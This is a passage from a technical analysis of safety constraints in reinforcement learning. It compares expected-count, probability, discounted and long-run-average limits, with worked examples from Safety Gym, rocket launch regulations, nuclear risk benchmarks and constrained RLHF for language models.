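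Their lunar lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the run with a probability of 95%. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of safe landings was 84.3% with no constraint and 89.0% with the count constraint. With the probability constraint, it was 93.3% or 95.3%, depending on how the algorithm estimated the constraint's gradient. The 93.3% version earned about as much reward as training with the count constraint, and the 95.3% version earned nearly as much as training with no constraint. The 89.0% is surprisingly low, because any policy that meets the threshold in Theorem 1 is at least 95% safe. Either training failed to meet that threshold or the experiment used a looser one, so the shortfall isn't evidence against the constraint itself.

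They ran a further test on two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. The probability constraint did better on both reward and safety:

| Task | Constraint | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | none | 14.79 | 80.6% |
| PointGoal1 | count | 5.63 | 89.4% |
| PointGoal1 | probability | 6.76 | 94.3% |
| CarGoal1 | none | 17.65 | 79.9% |
| CarGoal1 | count | 7.85 | 89.4% |
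| CarGoal1 | probability | 14.62 | 99.1% |

The learning algorithms differed between the two constraints, which may explain part of the gap. It is also unclear what the safety column measures. Chen and colleagues evaluated ten policies five times each. If each evaluation was a single run, the share of safe runs would be a multiple of 2%, but none of the six figures is. They may instead be shares of safe steps, which would be a poor guide to the probability of a safe run.

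Later results point the other way. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested both constraints on six tasks of 200 steps, with a target of 95% safe runs:

| Task | Count: reward | Count: safe runs | Probability: reward | Probability: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 373.8 | 60% | 3.1 | 61% |
| BallCircle | 103.3 | 63% | 18.1 | 81% |
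| BallReach | 0.93 | 66% | −0.66 | 76% |
| CarRun | 240.7 | 56% | 71.2 | 87% |
| CarCircle | 54.9 | 75% | 26.9 | 96% |
| CarReach | 1.18 | 89% | 0.01 | 97% |

Policies trained with the probability constraint were safer, though by only one point in BallRun, and earned far less reward in every environment. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best policies that satisfy each constraint. None of the count-trained policies reached 95%, so they earned their rewards by breaking the limit. Only two of the probability-trained policies reached 95%. Chen and Paternain blame the high variance of the probability's gradient estimate, which depends on the whole episode.

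They propose limiting the expected number of short windows of consecutive states, six at a time in the experiments, that contain an unsafe state. Compared with training with a limit on the expected number of unsafe states, this raised the reward on five of the six tasks and the share of safe runs on five, but that share was still only 80% to 88%. They describe the constraint as lying between the other two, which is misleading about its strictness, because a single unsafe state in the middle of a run falls in six windows and is counted six times, but is counted only once under either of the other constraints. The improvement must therefore come from easier training and not from a looser limit.

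### Whether the two limits are really different

Mestres and colleagues state that the count and probability limits are not equivalent, and Chen and colleagues prefer the probability limit partly for this reason. The claim is correct if the cost depends only on the current state. Suppose a designer assigns cost a to each safe state and b to each unsafe one, and wants a total of 0 for safe runs and 1 for all others. The safe runs require a = 0, and runs with one unsafe state then require b = 1. But a run with two unsafe states then has a total cost of 2. If the designer instead assigns a cost of 1 only to each move from a safe state to an unsafe one, a long stay in unsafe states adds only 1, but a run with three such moves has a total cost of 3.

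With a failure flag in the state, the designer can count only the first such move, so the total is 0 or 1 on every run. The two limits then allow exactly the same policies. The difference therefore comes from what the state records, not from using an expected-cost limit. Wachi and colleagues compare constraints on one fixed MDP, which rules out adding the flag. Chen and colleagues' general formulation allows any cost on states and actions, so adding the flag to the state would turn that formulation into their probability constraint. Their basic gradient formula is the one that REINFORCE, a standard training method, gives when the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of every completely safe run.

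But the flag doubles the number of states and gives the algorithm a nonzero cost at most once per run, whereas a count gives one at every unsafe step. The poor rewards on the six tasks suggest that this can matter a lot in training.

### What benchmark limits permit

At the same numerical limit, the count constraint is the stricter of the two. In practice, researchers often set it so high that it is far looser. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, introduced Safety Gym and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. The usual setting there is a limit of 25 on the expected cost of a 1,000-step episode, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. These are some of the policies it admits and rejects:

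| Policy | Expected count | Episodes with an unsafe step | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unsafe step in every episode | 1 | 100% | yes |
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 100% | yes |
| Entirely unsafe in 2% of episodes | 20 | 2% | yes |
| Entirely unsafe in 3% of episodes | 30 | 3% | no |

A policy can thus meet the limit with an unsafe step in every episode, or exceed it even though 97% of its episodes have none. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 requires an average safety of 97.5%. A policy whose steps each had an independent 2.5% chance of being unsafe would meet that limit, but only about one episode in 100 billion would have no unsafe steps. The limit does guarantee that at most a quarter of episodes have 100 or more unsafe steps. To guarantee that the probability of any unsafe step is at most 1%, the count limit would have to be 0.01, which is 2,500 times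 lower.

A limit of 25 is still acceptable for comparing algorithms on hazards that a simulated robot can drive through, but "satisfies the safety constraint" in a results table is not a statement about the probability of failure. Later benchmarks may use a different limit. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and extends the range of agents, tasks and constraint specifications. For any of these benchmarks, a reader needs to know which events incur a cost of 1, how often a run can incur it, and whether the limit is below 1.

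### What happens after the first failure

The flag creates the opposite problem. Suppose a delivery robot can hit a person and drive on, and each mission has 1,000 steps. Until the first collision, the chance of hitting someone is 1 in 99,500 per step, so the chance of at least one collision per mission is 1%. Under policy C, the robot drives just as carefully after a collision as before. Under policy D, it stops avoiding people after the first collision and hits someone on 10% of the remaining steps. If there is a collision, the first one happens about halfway through the mission on average, leaving about 500 steps.

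| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one collision | 1% | 1% |
| Expected collisions per mission | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Mean collisions on missions with any | 1.005 | about 51 |
| Probability of two or more collisions | 0.005% | 0.99% |

A flagged constraint does not distinguish between these policies. If D saves even a little time by not swerving, it earns a higher reward, so the algorithm will favor it. Schmid and colleagues' simulated vehicle, which continued through the restricted area after entering it, is a milder example of this problem.

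*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* removes part of the incentive by leaving failed runs out of the objective. Policy D then gains nothing by saving time after a collision, but the objective doesn't reward careful driving after one either. In the paper's own delivery simulation, where the robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%, the new objective cut the cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7 but risked costlier failed runs. The method was designed for irreversible violations, such as a plane crash, rather than reversible ones, such as an office at 26 °C when it should be 23 °C. The delivery robot doesn't fit either case, because the injury is permanent but the robot can go on to injure others.

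One remedy is to keep the 1% limit on the flagged cost, assign a separate cost of 1 to every collision, and limit the expected total of that second cost to, say, 0.02. C meets both limits, but D doesn't. The robot loses some reward because it has to stay careful after a failure, and the algorithm has to estimate a second cost and adjust a second weight.

This limit also allows more collisions per failed mission when failed missions are rarer. At a failure probability of 1% it allows an average of two, but at 0.1% it allows 20. A designer who wants an average of at most two in either case can require

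E[N] − 2 · P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0

where N now counts collisions. This is also an expected-cost limit, with a cost of −1 for the first collision and 1 for each later one. It must accompany the 1% limit and not replace it, since a policy could otherwise meet it by causing more single collisions.

The designer can instead limit the probability of k or more failures by replacing the flag with a counter that runs from 0 to k and adding a cost of 1 when the counter reaches k. With k = 2 and a limit of 0.1%, D exceeds the limit and C is well within it. The counter multiplies the number of states by k + 1, which matters for methods that compute a value for every state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* has a similar increase because it keeps a running total of its costs, so its grid includes a copy of every state for each cost level. Reaching k failures is also rarer than having one, so training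 runs provide fewer examples of it. Failures after the k-th still add no cost. If the designer already limits the expected count, a counter may be unnecessary, because a limit of 0.02 keeps the probability of ten or more collisions at or below 0.2%.

The owner can also make the robot stop after its first collision and wait for a person. C and D are then the same policy, and 1% of missions are left unfinished. This works for a wheeled robot but not for a drone in the air, which would fall if it stopped and may hurt someone else.

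### A legal limit on an expected count

Casualties are a natural case for a count, because ten are worse than one. The US launch rules in the eCFR combine such a count with several limits on probabilities. As of August 2026, the limits for each launch are:

| Who or what is at risk | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole* | expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations as a whole | expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
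| Any one member of the public | probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any one member of neighbouring staff | probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A critical asset | probability of losing its function | 1 in 1,000 |
| A critical payload | probability of losing its function | 1 in 10,000 |

*Excluding people in aircraft and neighbouring staff.

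The limit for the public is far below 1, so it caps the chance that a launch causes any public casualty at 1 in 10,000. If accidents that cause casualties cause ten on average, that chance is at most 1 in 100,000.

Expected casualties are also the sum of each person's probability of becoming a casualty. The collective limit alone would let a single person living near the launch site bear the entire risk of 1 in 10,000. The individual limit caps that person's risk at 1 in 1,000,000. The individual limit is tighter when fewer than 100 people are exposed, and above that number the collective limit prevents everyone from being at the individual limit at once.

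Neither limit rules out a very unlikely disaster, such as the earlier one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties, so the rules also require protection against high-consequence events in uncontrolled areas for each phase of flight. The operator can use flight abort, such as destroying a stray rocket before it reaches a town. Or it can instead demonstrate sufficient reliability, or show that no reasonably foreseeable failure mode would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes an acceptable way to show compliance.

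This last average, the conditional expected casualties, is similar to the factor m, which a limit on E[N] does not constrain. But it is conditional on a failure of the vehicle rather than on a casualty, so it can be well below 1. If one failure mode always causes the 100-casualty disaster, the conditional expected casualties for that mode are 100, or 100,000 times the threshold, and the operator has to rely on flight abort or demonstrated reliability. The criteria may change, because an Aerospace Rulemaking Committee has recommended reviewing them and redefining the protection against high-consequence events.

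## Choosing the span: one episode, many episodes or a long-run average

Every limit on the probability of failure covers some span of time or work. The way the designer adds up the costs determines which:

| The designer limits… | and the limit covers… |
|---|---|
| the chance of being unsafe at each step | each step separately |
| the total entry cost over T steps | one mission of T steps |
| the total entry cost until the task ends | one task, however long it takes |
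| the total entry cost over an endless run | the robot's entire future |
| the long-run average of a cost | no particular span |

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, warn that a system can meet a risk limit at every step and still have a poor chance of getting through the whole mission. The risk over the mission depends on how the steps are related. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe step is 1% if the same runs are unsafe throughout, 63% if the steps are independent, and 100% if every run is unsafe at exactly one step.

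### Many episodes, or many robots

A limit per episode starts afresh with each episode. If n episodes are independent and each has failure probability δ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − δ)^n

If each episode has a 0.1% chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent episodes is 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the owner has to limit the chance of failure in each episode to about 0.001%.

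If the episodes aren't independent, the formula may not hold, but the chance of at least one failure still can't exceed nδ, the expected number of failed episodes. A limit of 1%/n per episode is therefore always strict enough.

The same arithmetic applies to a fleet. If 1,000 delivery robots each make one trip a day with a 0.1% chance of being destroyed, and they fail independently, the owner loses one robot a day on average and at least one on 63% of days. The only danger might instead be a faulty software update that goes out on one day in 1,000 and destroys every robot. Each trip still has a 0.1% chance of failure and the average loss is still one robot a day, but the owner loses nothing on 99.9% of days and the whole fleet on the rest. Any per-trip limit that allows the first case also allows the second. An owner worried about losing the whole fleet at once has to model it as one system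 and assign a cost of 1 to any day on which, say, at least 500 robots fail.

If a single failure would end the programme, the n episodes are effectively one long mission. The designer can carry the failure flag from one episode to the next and limit the total cost over all of them. Simulators usually reset everything between episodes, so it is often easier to divide the limit by n and apply the result to each episode.

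### A language model's replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce replies that score well with a second model, which has learned to predict human preferences. RLHF traditionally treats a whole reply as a single step, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Each episode begins with a prompt and ends with the reply, so a limit per episode is a limit per reply. If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a service that sends a million independent replies a day will send at least one harmful reply on 63% of days.

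When an episode has only one step, a failure can't recur within it and discounting has no effect. If harmful replies cost 1 and others cost 0, the expected cost would therefore equal the probability of a harmful reply, but most constraints in this literature use a different cost.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model that gives each reply a real number, normally positive if the reply is harmful and negative if it is harmless. They wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they instead required the average cost to be at most −d, and described d as a way to control the probability of harmful replies. A larger d may well lower that probability, but the constraint doesn't determine how low it will be.

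Under an expected-cost limit, harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is harmful. The researchers also started from a model that met the limit on average while nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit made it no safer.

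One can work out what such a limit does guarantee if costs have a known minimum. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that they lie between −Cmax and Cmax. Harmful replies cost more than 0 and harmless ones at least −Cmax, so an average of at most −d implies

share of harmful replies < 1 − d/Cmax

If Cmax is 20, a limit of −10 guarantees only that fewer than half of the replies are harmful. To guarantee that fewer than 1% are harmful, the limit would have to be −19.8, almost the lowest cost possible.

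Later methods change different parts of this constraint:

| Method | Cost of a reply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | any real number | average at most −d |
| Peng and colleagues | any real number, with negative values set to 0 | no reply above 0 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | any real number | average at most τ, with a stated confidence |
| Pandit and colleagues | a score between 0 and 1 | average at most d |

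Setting negative costs to zero stops them from offsetting positive ones. But requiring that no reply be harmful sets the risk limit to zero, so an owner who would accept one harmful reply in a million cannot specify that higher limit.

Chittepu and colleagues' constraint includes a probability, δ, which is the largest acceptable chance that their procedure returns a model whose average cost is above the limit. A model could almost certainly meet that limit and still give harmful replies half the time. They also train the cost model entirely on comparisons between pairs of replies, which determine only differences in cost. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so the training objective alone doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

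*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with stochastic dominance, a condition on the whole distribution of costs. For comparison, it also trains models with the original method, using a limit of −10, which can't be a probability. The older constraint is still a standard reference point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, presents it as a limit on the average of a learned cost.

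Of these costs, the one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to an indicator. The method trains a classifier on replies labelled 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and limits its average score. If the classifier is calibrated, so that 20% of replies scoring 0.2 are unsafe, for example, the average score equals the probability of an unsafe reply. The published examples suggest caution when the limit is small. One safe reply about picking a lock scores 0.05, and a safe refusal to help someone obtain government data scores 0.35. A model that gave only replies like these would exceed a 1% limit even though every reply was safe. The classifier agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time, so its errors could easily be larger than a 1% risk.

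Even with a perfect indicator, the cost would be averaged over prompts, just as the robot's risk is averaged over starting states. A 0.1% limit would therefore allow a model to always respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, and anyone who knows such a prompt will get a harmful reply on the first attempt.

### A mission without an end

A designer who wants to cover the robot's whole future might add up the entry cost over all steps, without discounting. The expected total is then the probability that the robot ever fails. If every policy has at least a chance p_min > 0 of failing at each step, the chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − p_min)^T, which approaches zero as T grows. Every policy then eventually fails with probability 1, so none can meet a limit below 1.

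Even if the minimum failure probability is one in a million per step, at least half of all robots fail within about 693,000 steps, and at least 99% within 4.6 million. Relaxing the limit from 1% to 90% still leaves the constraint infeasible.

A system can meet a failure limit over an endless span if its risk eventually stops or falls fast enough. The example robot, which has a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step, could work for 100 steps and then park in its depot forever. If parking carries no risk, its lifetime failure probability is 0.995%. If a machine's risk is 0.1% in its first year and halves every year after that, its lifetime risk is at most 0.2%. For a robot that has to keep working at a steady risk, the owner needs a different span.

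### A fixed horizon, or the end of the task

The simplest alternative is to limit the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps, such as a year of operation. Algorithms for endless runs can handle this if the designer adds the time to the state and sends every run to an absorbing state at the final step, as *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* explains.

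The choice of horizon can change which policy is safer. A risky repair might have a 0.5% chance of destroying a machine but reduce its hazard from 10 to 1 in 100,000 per step afterwards:

| Horizon after the decision | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 0.54% | 0.40% |
| 1,000 steps | 1.5% | 9.5% |

The repair looks like a mistake over a short horizon because most of its benefit comes later. The horizon should therefore be long enough to include the benefits of precautions.

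Which of two policies is more likely to have failed can keep changing however long the horizon is. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) compares a policy that has a 50% chance of reaching a state at each step with one whose chance cycles through 0, 7/8 and 0. If that state is a failure, the first policy is more likely to have failed after one step, and the second is more likely to have failed after two. After three steps they are equally likely to have failed, and the pattern then repeats forever.

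A fixed horizon also leaves out what happens just after it. If a drone is 50 metres up with an empty battery at step T, it has not yet crashed, so the coming crash doesn't count towards a limit on crashes within T steps. The designer can prevent this by also counting it as a failure if the drone is not on the ground at step T.

For work that comes in separate jobs, it is often more natural to stop adding when the task is complete. The expected total is then the probability of failing before completion, even though the length of the task is random. With a constant hazard p there is a convenient formula:

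P(failure before completion) = p × average number of steps taken

where a failed run counts up to and including the failure. This holds because each step the robot takes adds p to the expected number of failures, and a run has at most one. At 1 in 10,000 per step, a 1% limit therefore caps the average task at 100 steps, however much individual tasks vary. The formula holds even if the robot decides when to stop.

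The task has to end eventually, or the robot needs somewhere safe to wait, since otherwise the mission is again endless. The owner also has to fix what counts as one task, because splitting a delivery into ten legs and allowing a 1% risk for each raises the permitted risk for the delivery to 9.6%.

Discounting has the effect of a mission that may stop at random after any step, whether or not the task is complete.

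### The long-run average when failure is permanent

Averaging avoids the need to choose a horizon, but with permanent failure the result depends on the cost being averaged.

The long-run average of an entry cost is always zero. The total cost is at most 1, so the average over N steps is at most 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows. Even a robot that drives off the loading dock on its first step has a long-run average cost of 0, so every policy satisfies the constraint, whatever its limit.

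A per-step cost gives a more useful answer. Once the robot has failed, it pays 1 on every step forever, and the safe steps at the beginning make up a smaller and smaller share of the run. Its average tends to 1. A run that never fails has an average of 0. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of ever failing:

lim (N → ∞) (1/N) · E[c(1) + … + c(N)] = P(τ < ∞)

*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves this for two-player games. An MDP is the special case in which one player has only one action. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues describe the same conversion for a single decision maker, which makes the target state absorbing and assigns a payoff of 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

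A long-run average suits jobs that end for good in either success or failure. If a delivery robot incurs a cost of 0 per step after reaching its goal and 1 per step after failing, its expected long-run average cost is the probability that the delivery fails. But a robot that works indefinitely with some minimum risk at every step will eventually fail, so its average is 1 under every policy. The average is therefore the same for a reckless robot that lasts 100 steps and a careful one that lasts ten million.

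Many algorithms for average costs also assume that the average does not depend on where the run starts. That assumption fails here because the average is 1 from a failed state and may be close to 0 from a safe one. These algorithms can therefore give wrong results even though the constraint is correct.

A more common mistake is to use this per-step cost on a mission of finite length and divide by the number of steps. The result is no longer the failure probability. It is the average of the failure probabilities over all the shorter spans:

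(1/T) · [P(τ ≤ 1) + P(τ ≤ 2) + … + P(τ ≤ T)]

In a mission of 1,000 steps, a robot that fails on transition 991 incurs a cost of 1 on each of the last ten transitions, which averages to 0.01 per step. A policy that destroys the robot at that point on every mission therefore meets a 1% limit with a failure probability of 100%. The error is smaller when the hazard is small and steady, where a 1% limit allows a failure probability of about 2%. But training can produce a policy that exploits the averaging, because postponing a dangerous action lowers its average cost. The designer should add up the entry cost without dividing, or charge the per-step cost only on the last transition, when it equals the failure flag.

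### When the robot recovers or is replaced

If someone repairs or replaces the robot after each failure and work resumes, the long-run average of the entry cost is no longer zero. It is the failure rate, the average number of failures per step. For episodes that follow one another independently,

failure rate = failure probability per episode / average episode length

A rate and a probability per episode can rank policies in opposite orders. Compare a slow policy, which fails on 2% of its 2,000-step episodes, with a fast one, which fails on 0.5% of its 100-step episodes:

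| | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per episode | 2% | 0.5% |
| Failures per 100,000 steps | 1 | 5 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 episodes | 20 | 5 |
| Expected failures in 1 million steps | 10 | 50 |

A limit of 1% per episode admits the fast policy and rejects the slow one, while a limit of 2 failures per 100,000 steps does the reverse. The fast policy loses fewer robots if the owner has a fixed number of deliveries to make and each takes one episode under either policy, but the slow policy loses fewer if the robots patrol a site around the clock.

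Limiting the failure rate per step when the risk per delivery matters also creates an incentive to waste time. A delivery robot that takes 100 steps per delivery, with a 2% chance of failure, has a rate of 20 failures per 100,000 steps. If it first circles an empty car park for 1,900 harmless steps, the rate falls to 1 per 100,000, but the delivery still has a 2% chance of failure.

Repair time has a similar effect if it counts toward the total number of steps. Suppose each failure under the fast policy puts the robot in the workshop for 10,000 steps. This adds an average of 50 steps per episode and lowers the failure rate from 5 to 3.3 per 100,000 steps. The designer can avoid this by counting only operating steps.

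Even at a low failure rate, the robot is certain to fail eventually if the process keeps returning to its starting state with the same positive chance q of a failure before each return. The chance of no failure in n rounds is (1 − q)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. The slow policy has an even chance of failing within about 35 episodes, or 70,000 steps. The fast policy takes more episodes to reach an even chance, about 139, but only 13,900 steps.

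This matters when a simulator resets the robot after each crash but the real robot has no replacement. The simulated average is a rate, and the owner has to convert it into a probability over the real robot's mission.

### From a rate to a probability

Over T steps of steady operation at a failure rate f, the expected number of failures is fT, which again bounds the probability of at least one:

P(at least one failure in T steps) ≤ fT

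At 1 failure per 100,000 steps, the bound is 1% for a span of 1,000 steps. For 100,000 steps it is 100%, which says nothing. How far the true probability lies below the bound depends on the pattern of failures. The figures below all assume the same rate and a span that starts at a random time:

| Pattern of failures | Within 1,000 steps | Within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1% | 100% |
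| Independent | 0.995% | 63% |
| In short clusters of ten | about 0.1% | about 9.5% |

Clustering makes a failure-free span more likely, because the same number of failures falls into fewer groups. It also makes the bad spans worse, since ten failures in quick succession may overwhelm a repair team that could have dealt with them one at a time. In a simulator, clusters can be an artefact of the reset. If the reset puts a crashed robot back at the edge of the same pit, the robot may fall in ten times, whereas a real robot would have been lost at the first fall. The failure rate then overstates the chance of losing the real robot by a factor of about ten.

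The bound can also understate the risk, because what happens at the start of a run has no lasting effect on a long-run average. Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of crashing on its first take-off and a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 per step after that. Its long-run rate is 1 in 100,000, so fT over its first 1,000 steps is 1%, but the true risk is about 11%. The designer needs a separate limit on the risk at the start.

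In nuclear power, core-damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel in a reactor's core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. A rate suits power reactors because they run for decades and have no natural episode. At the benchmark rate, the probability that one reactor suffers core damage over 40 years is at most 0.4%. Over the same period, 100 reactors would have 0.4 expected accidents, or a 33% chance of at least one if the reactors are independent.

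An annual figure also averages over quiet and dangerous periods. A plant could incur half of its yearly risk during a single week of maintenance, when some safety systems are out of service. That week would be 51 times as risky as the average week in the rest of the year, yet the annual total would still be at the benchmark. To prevent such a peak, the owner needs a weekly risk limit as well.

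## How discounting hides late failures, and how to correct for it

With a discount factor γ, a failure on transition τ adds γ^(τ−1) to the total cost instead of 1. The expected total is then the discounted failure cost:

D = E[γ^(τ−1)]

Runs that never fail contribute 0. At γ = 0.99, a failure on transition 11 has a weight of 0.90, and a failure on transition 1,001 has a weight of 0.00004.

No failure has a weight above 1, so D never exceeds the probability of failure over the period over which the designer sums costs. The two are equal only if every failure happens on the first transition. D is therefore a lower bound on the failure probability, whereas a safety limit requires an upper bound. If a designer keeps D below 1%, the probability of failure can still be far higher.

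### What a discounted limit lets through

The example robot has the same hazard p on every step, so it first fails on transition t with probability p(1 − p)^(t−1). Multiplying by γ^(t−1) and adding over all t gives a series in which each term is γ(1 − p) times the one before. Its sum is

D = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 1/10,000 and γ = 0.99, D is 0.0099. The robot meets a 1% limit on D, although it fails on 9.5% of 1,000-step missions and is certain to fail eventually. About 64% of D comes from failures in the first 100 steps, but only 1% of failures happen that early.

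The formula does not include the mission length, so at γ = 0.99, a 1% limit on D allows a hazard of up to about 1 in 9,900 per step whether the mission lasts 1,000 steps or 10,000. A 1% limit on the failure probability over 10,000 steps would require a hazard a hundred times lower.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. These three face a 1% limit on D at γ = 0.99:

| Policy | Failure probability | D | Within the limit? |
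|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on transition 1 in 2% of runs | 2% | 0.0200 | no |
| Fails on transition 501 in 50% of runs | 50% | 0.0033 | yes |
| Fails on transition 460 in every run | 100% | 0.0099 | yes |

Training can find such policies even when the environment contains no unusual hazard. Suppose a shortcut has a 2.7% chance of destroying the robot, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01. A policy that takes the shortcut immediately exceeds the limit. If the robot first waits for 100 harmless steps, discounting reduces the shortcut's expected cost to 37% of 0.027, which is just under 0.01, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

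Discounting the reward at the same rate doesn't remove this problem. A policy that waits 100 steps and then takes the shortcut on every mission has the same discounted reward and cost as one that takes it immediately on 37% of missions. The algorithm ranks them equally, but the first destroys 2.7% of robots and the second destroys 1%.

Kushwaha and colleagues equate the discounted sum D with the failure probability, which is nearly right when failures come early. At γ = 0.99, D is at least 90% of the failure probability if all failures happen within the first 11 transitions. But anyone who takes a discounted constraint from their survey, or from Wachi and colleagues' survey, has to change the discount factor to 1 before reading the limit as a probability.

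A related trap is the factor 1 − γ, by which some papers multiply a discounted sum so that a cost of 1 on every step adds up to 1. With an entry cost, the total can then never exceed 1 − γ, and at γ = 0.99 every policy satisfies a 1% limit. The factor is correct for a robot that pays a per-step cost of 1 forever after failing, because

(1 − γ) · (γ^(τ−1) + γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^(τ−1)

and the expected total is again D. Leaving the factor out in this case makes the limit 100 times stricter at γ = 0.99, but it doesn't solve the problem of late failures. A policy that always destroys the robot on transition 918 still passes at 1%.

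### A mission that ends at random

A limit on D is an exact limit on a failure probability, but for a different mission. Imagine that after every transition the mission ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot is doing, and otherwise continues. The mission then reaches transition t with probability γ^(t−1). A failure due on transition t happens only if the mission gets that far, so

P(failure before the mission ends) = P(τ = 1) + γ·P(τ = 2) + γ²·P(τ = 3) + … = E[γ^(τ−1)]

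These missions last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. At γ = 0.99 the average is 100 steps, half of the missions end within 69 steps, and about one in 23,000 reaches transition 1,000. A policy that always fails on transition 460 can pass because only 1% of the imagined missions last that long.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, use this reading for the opposite kind of problem. They maximise the probability that a process reaches a target set before it enters a "cemetery" set, as when an aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision. They also consider a version that discounts the reward for reaching the target. The discounted reward equals the probability of reaching the target before the cemetery set and by a random stopping time, which is independent of the process and equals n with probability (1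 − γ)γ^n.

In their problem, discounting favours policies that reach the target early, which is often desirable. Applied to a failure set, the same algebra favours policies that fail late. Their stopping time can be 0, when the mission ends before its first transition. They therefore weight arrival on transition τ by γ^τ rather than γ^(τ−1), a difference of 1% at γ = 0.99.

Paternain and colleagues give a similar conversion between random and discounted missions, but theirs contains an extra factor of 1 − γ because they use the probability that the mission ends exactly at time t instead of the correct probability, that it lasts at least until t. A designer who used their formula with γ = 0.99 would calculate a cost 100 times too small.

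*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* reaches the same result through an average over horizons. Its constraint takes the probability of staying safe over each number of steps h, multiplies it by a weight that shrinks like γ^h, and requires the weighted average to be at least 1 − δ. In the notation used here, the corresponding average of the failure probabilities is

(1 − γ) · [P(τ ≤ 1) + γ·P(τ ≤ 2) + γ²·P(τ ≤ 3) + …]

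The proof changes the order of the sums. A failure on transition t counts towards P(τ ≤ h) for every horizon h from t onwards. The weights on those horizons add up to

(1 − γ) · (γ^(t−1) + γ^t + …) = γ^(t−1)

so each failure enters the average with exactly the weight that discounting gives it.

The paper calls δ "the tolerated failure probability", which is accurate for this average but not for any particular mission. At γ = 0.99, horizons of up to 100 steps get 63% of the weight and horizons beyond 1,000 steps get 0.004%, so a robot may have a low average failure probability even if it is almost certain to fail over a long mission.

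The same caution applies to the safety guarantee for the paper's algorithm, which trains a policy while a backup policy takes over in dangerous situations. The guarantee is that the trained policy's discounted failure cost exceeds the backup's by at most ε, where ε measures how far training stopped from the best achievable result. If the backup never fails, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the guarantee alone still allows a policy that fails on every run at around transition 460.

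Two indexing details matter when reusing the formulas. The paper applies the cost in the failed state, one step after entry, which gives E[γ^τ]. Its main text also ends an h-step trajectory one state earlier than the proof assumes. Each discrepancy changes the total by a factor of γ, which is negligible at γ = 0.99 but would be a 10% difference at γ = 0.9.

### When the random mission is the right model

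Some missions really do end at random. Suppose a company rents out machines, and customers return them after 5,000 steps on average, with the same chance of return on every step. If the company cares only about failures in the customer's hands, it should set

γ = 1 − 1/5,000 = 0.9998

With the example robot's hazard, D is then 33%, which equals the share of machines that fail before they are returned. A limit over a fixed number of steps would fit this business less well.

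However, the model requires the chance of ending to be the same on every step and not depend on the danger. If customers tend to return a machine when it starts to wobble, many of the predicted failures never happen and D is too high. Failures after the end must also be harmless to whoever sets the limit. The rental company meets this condition if it scraps returned machines, but not if it rents them out again.

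A designer can relax the first condition by letting the chance of ending depend on the state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to convert a problem with a different discount factor in each state into one with a single factor. The conversion adds a sink state, which has no further rewards or costs, and makes the process jump there with a probability that accounts for the difference between the factors. For example, if a robot's discount factor is 0.999 indoors and 0.99 outdoors, the converted problem uses 0.999 everywhere and sends the robot to the sink on 0.9% of its outdoor steps. The conversion also scales up the rewards to compensate for the jumps.

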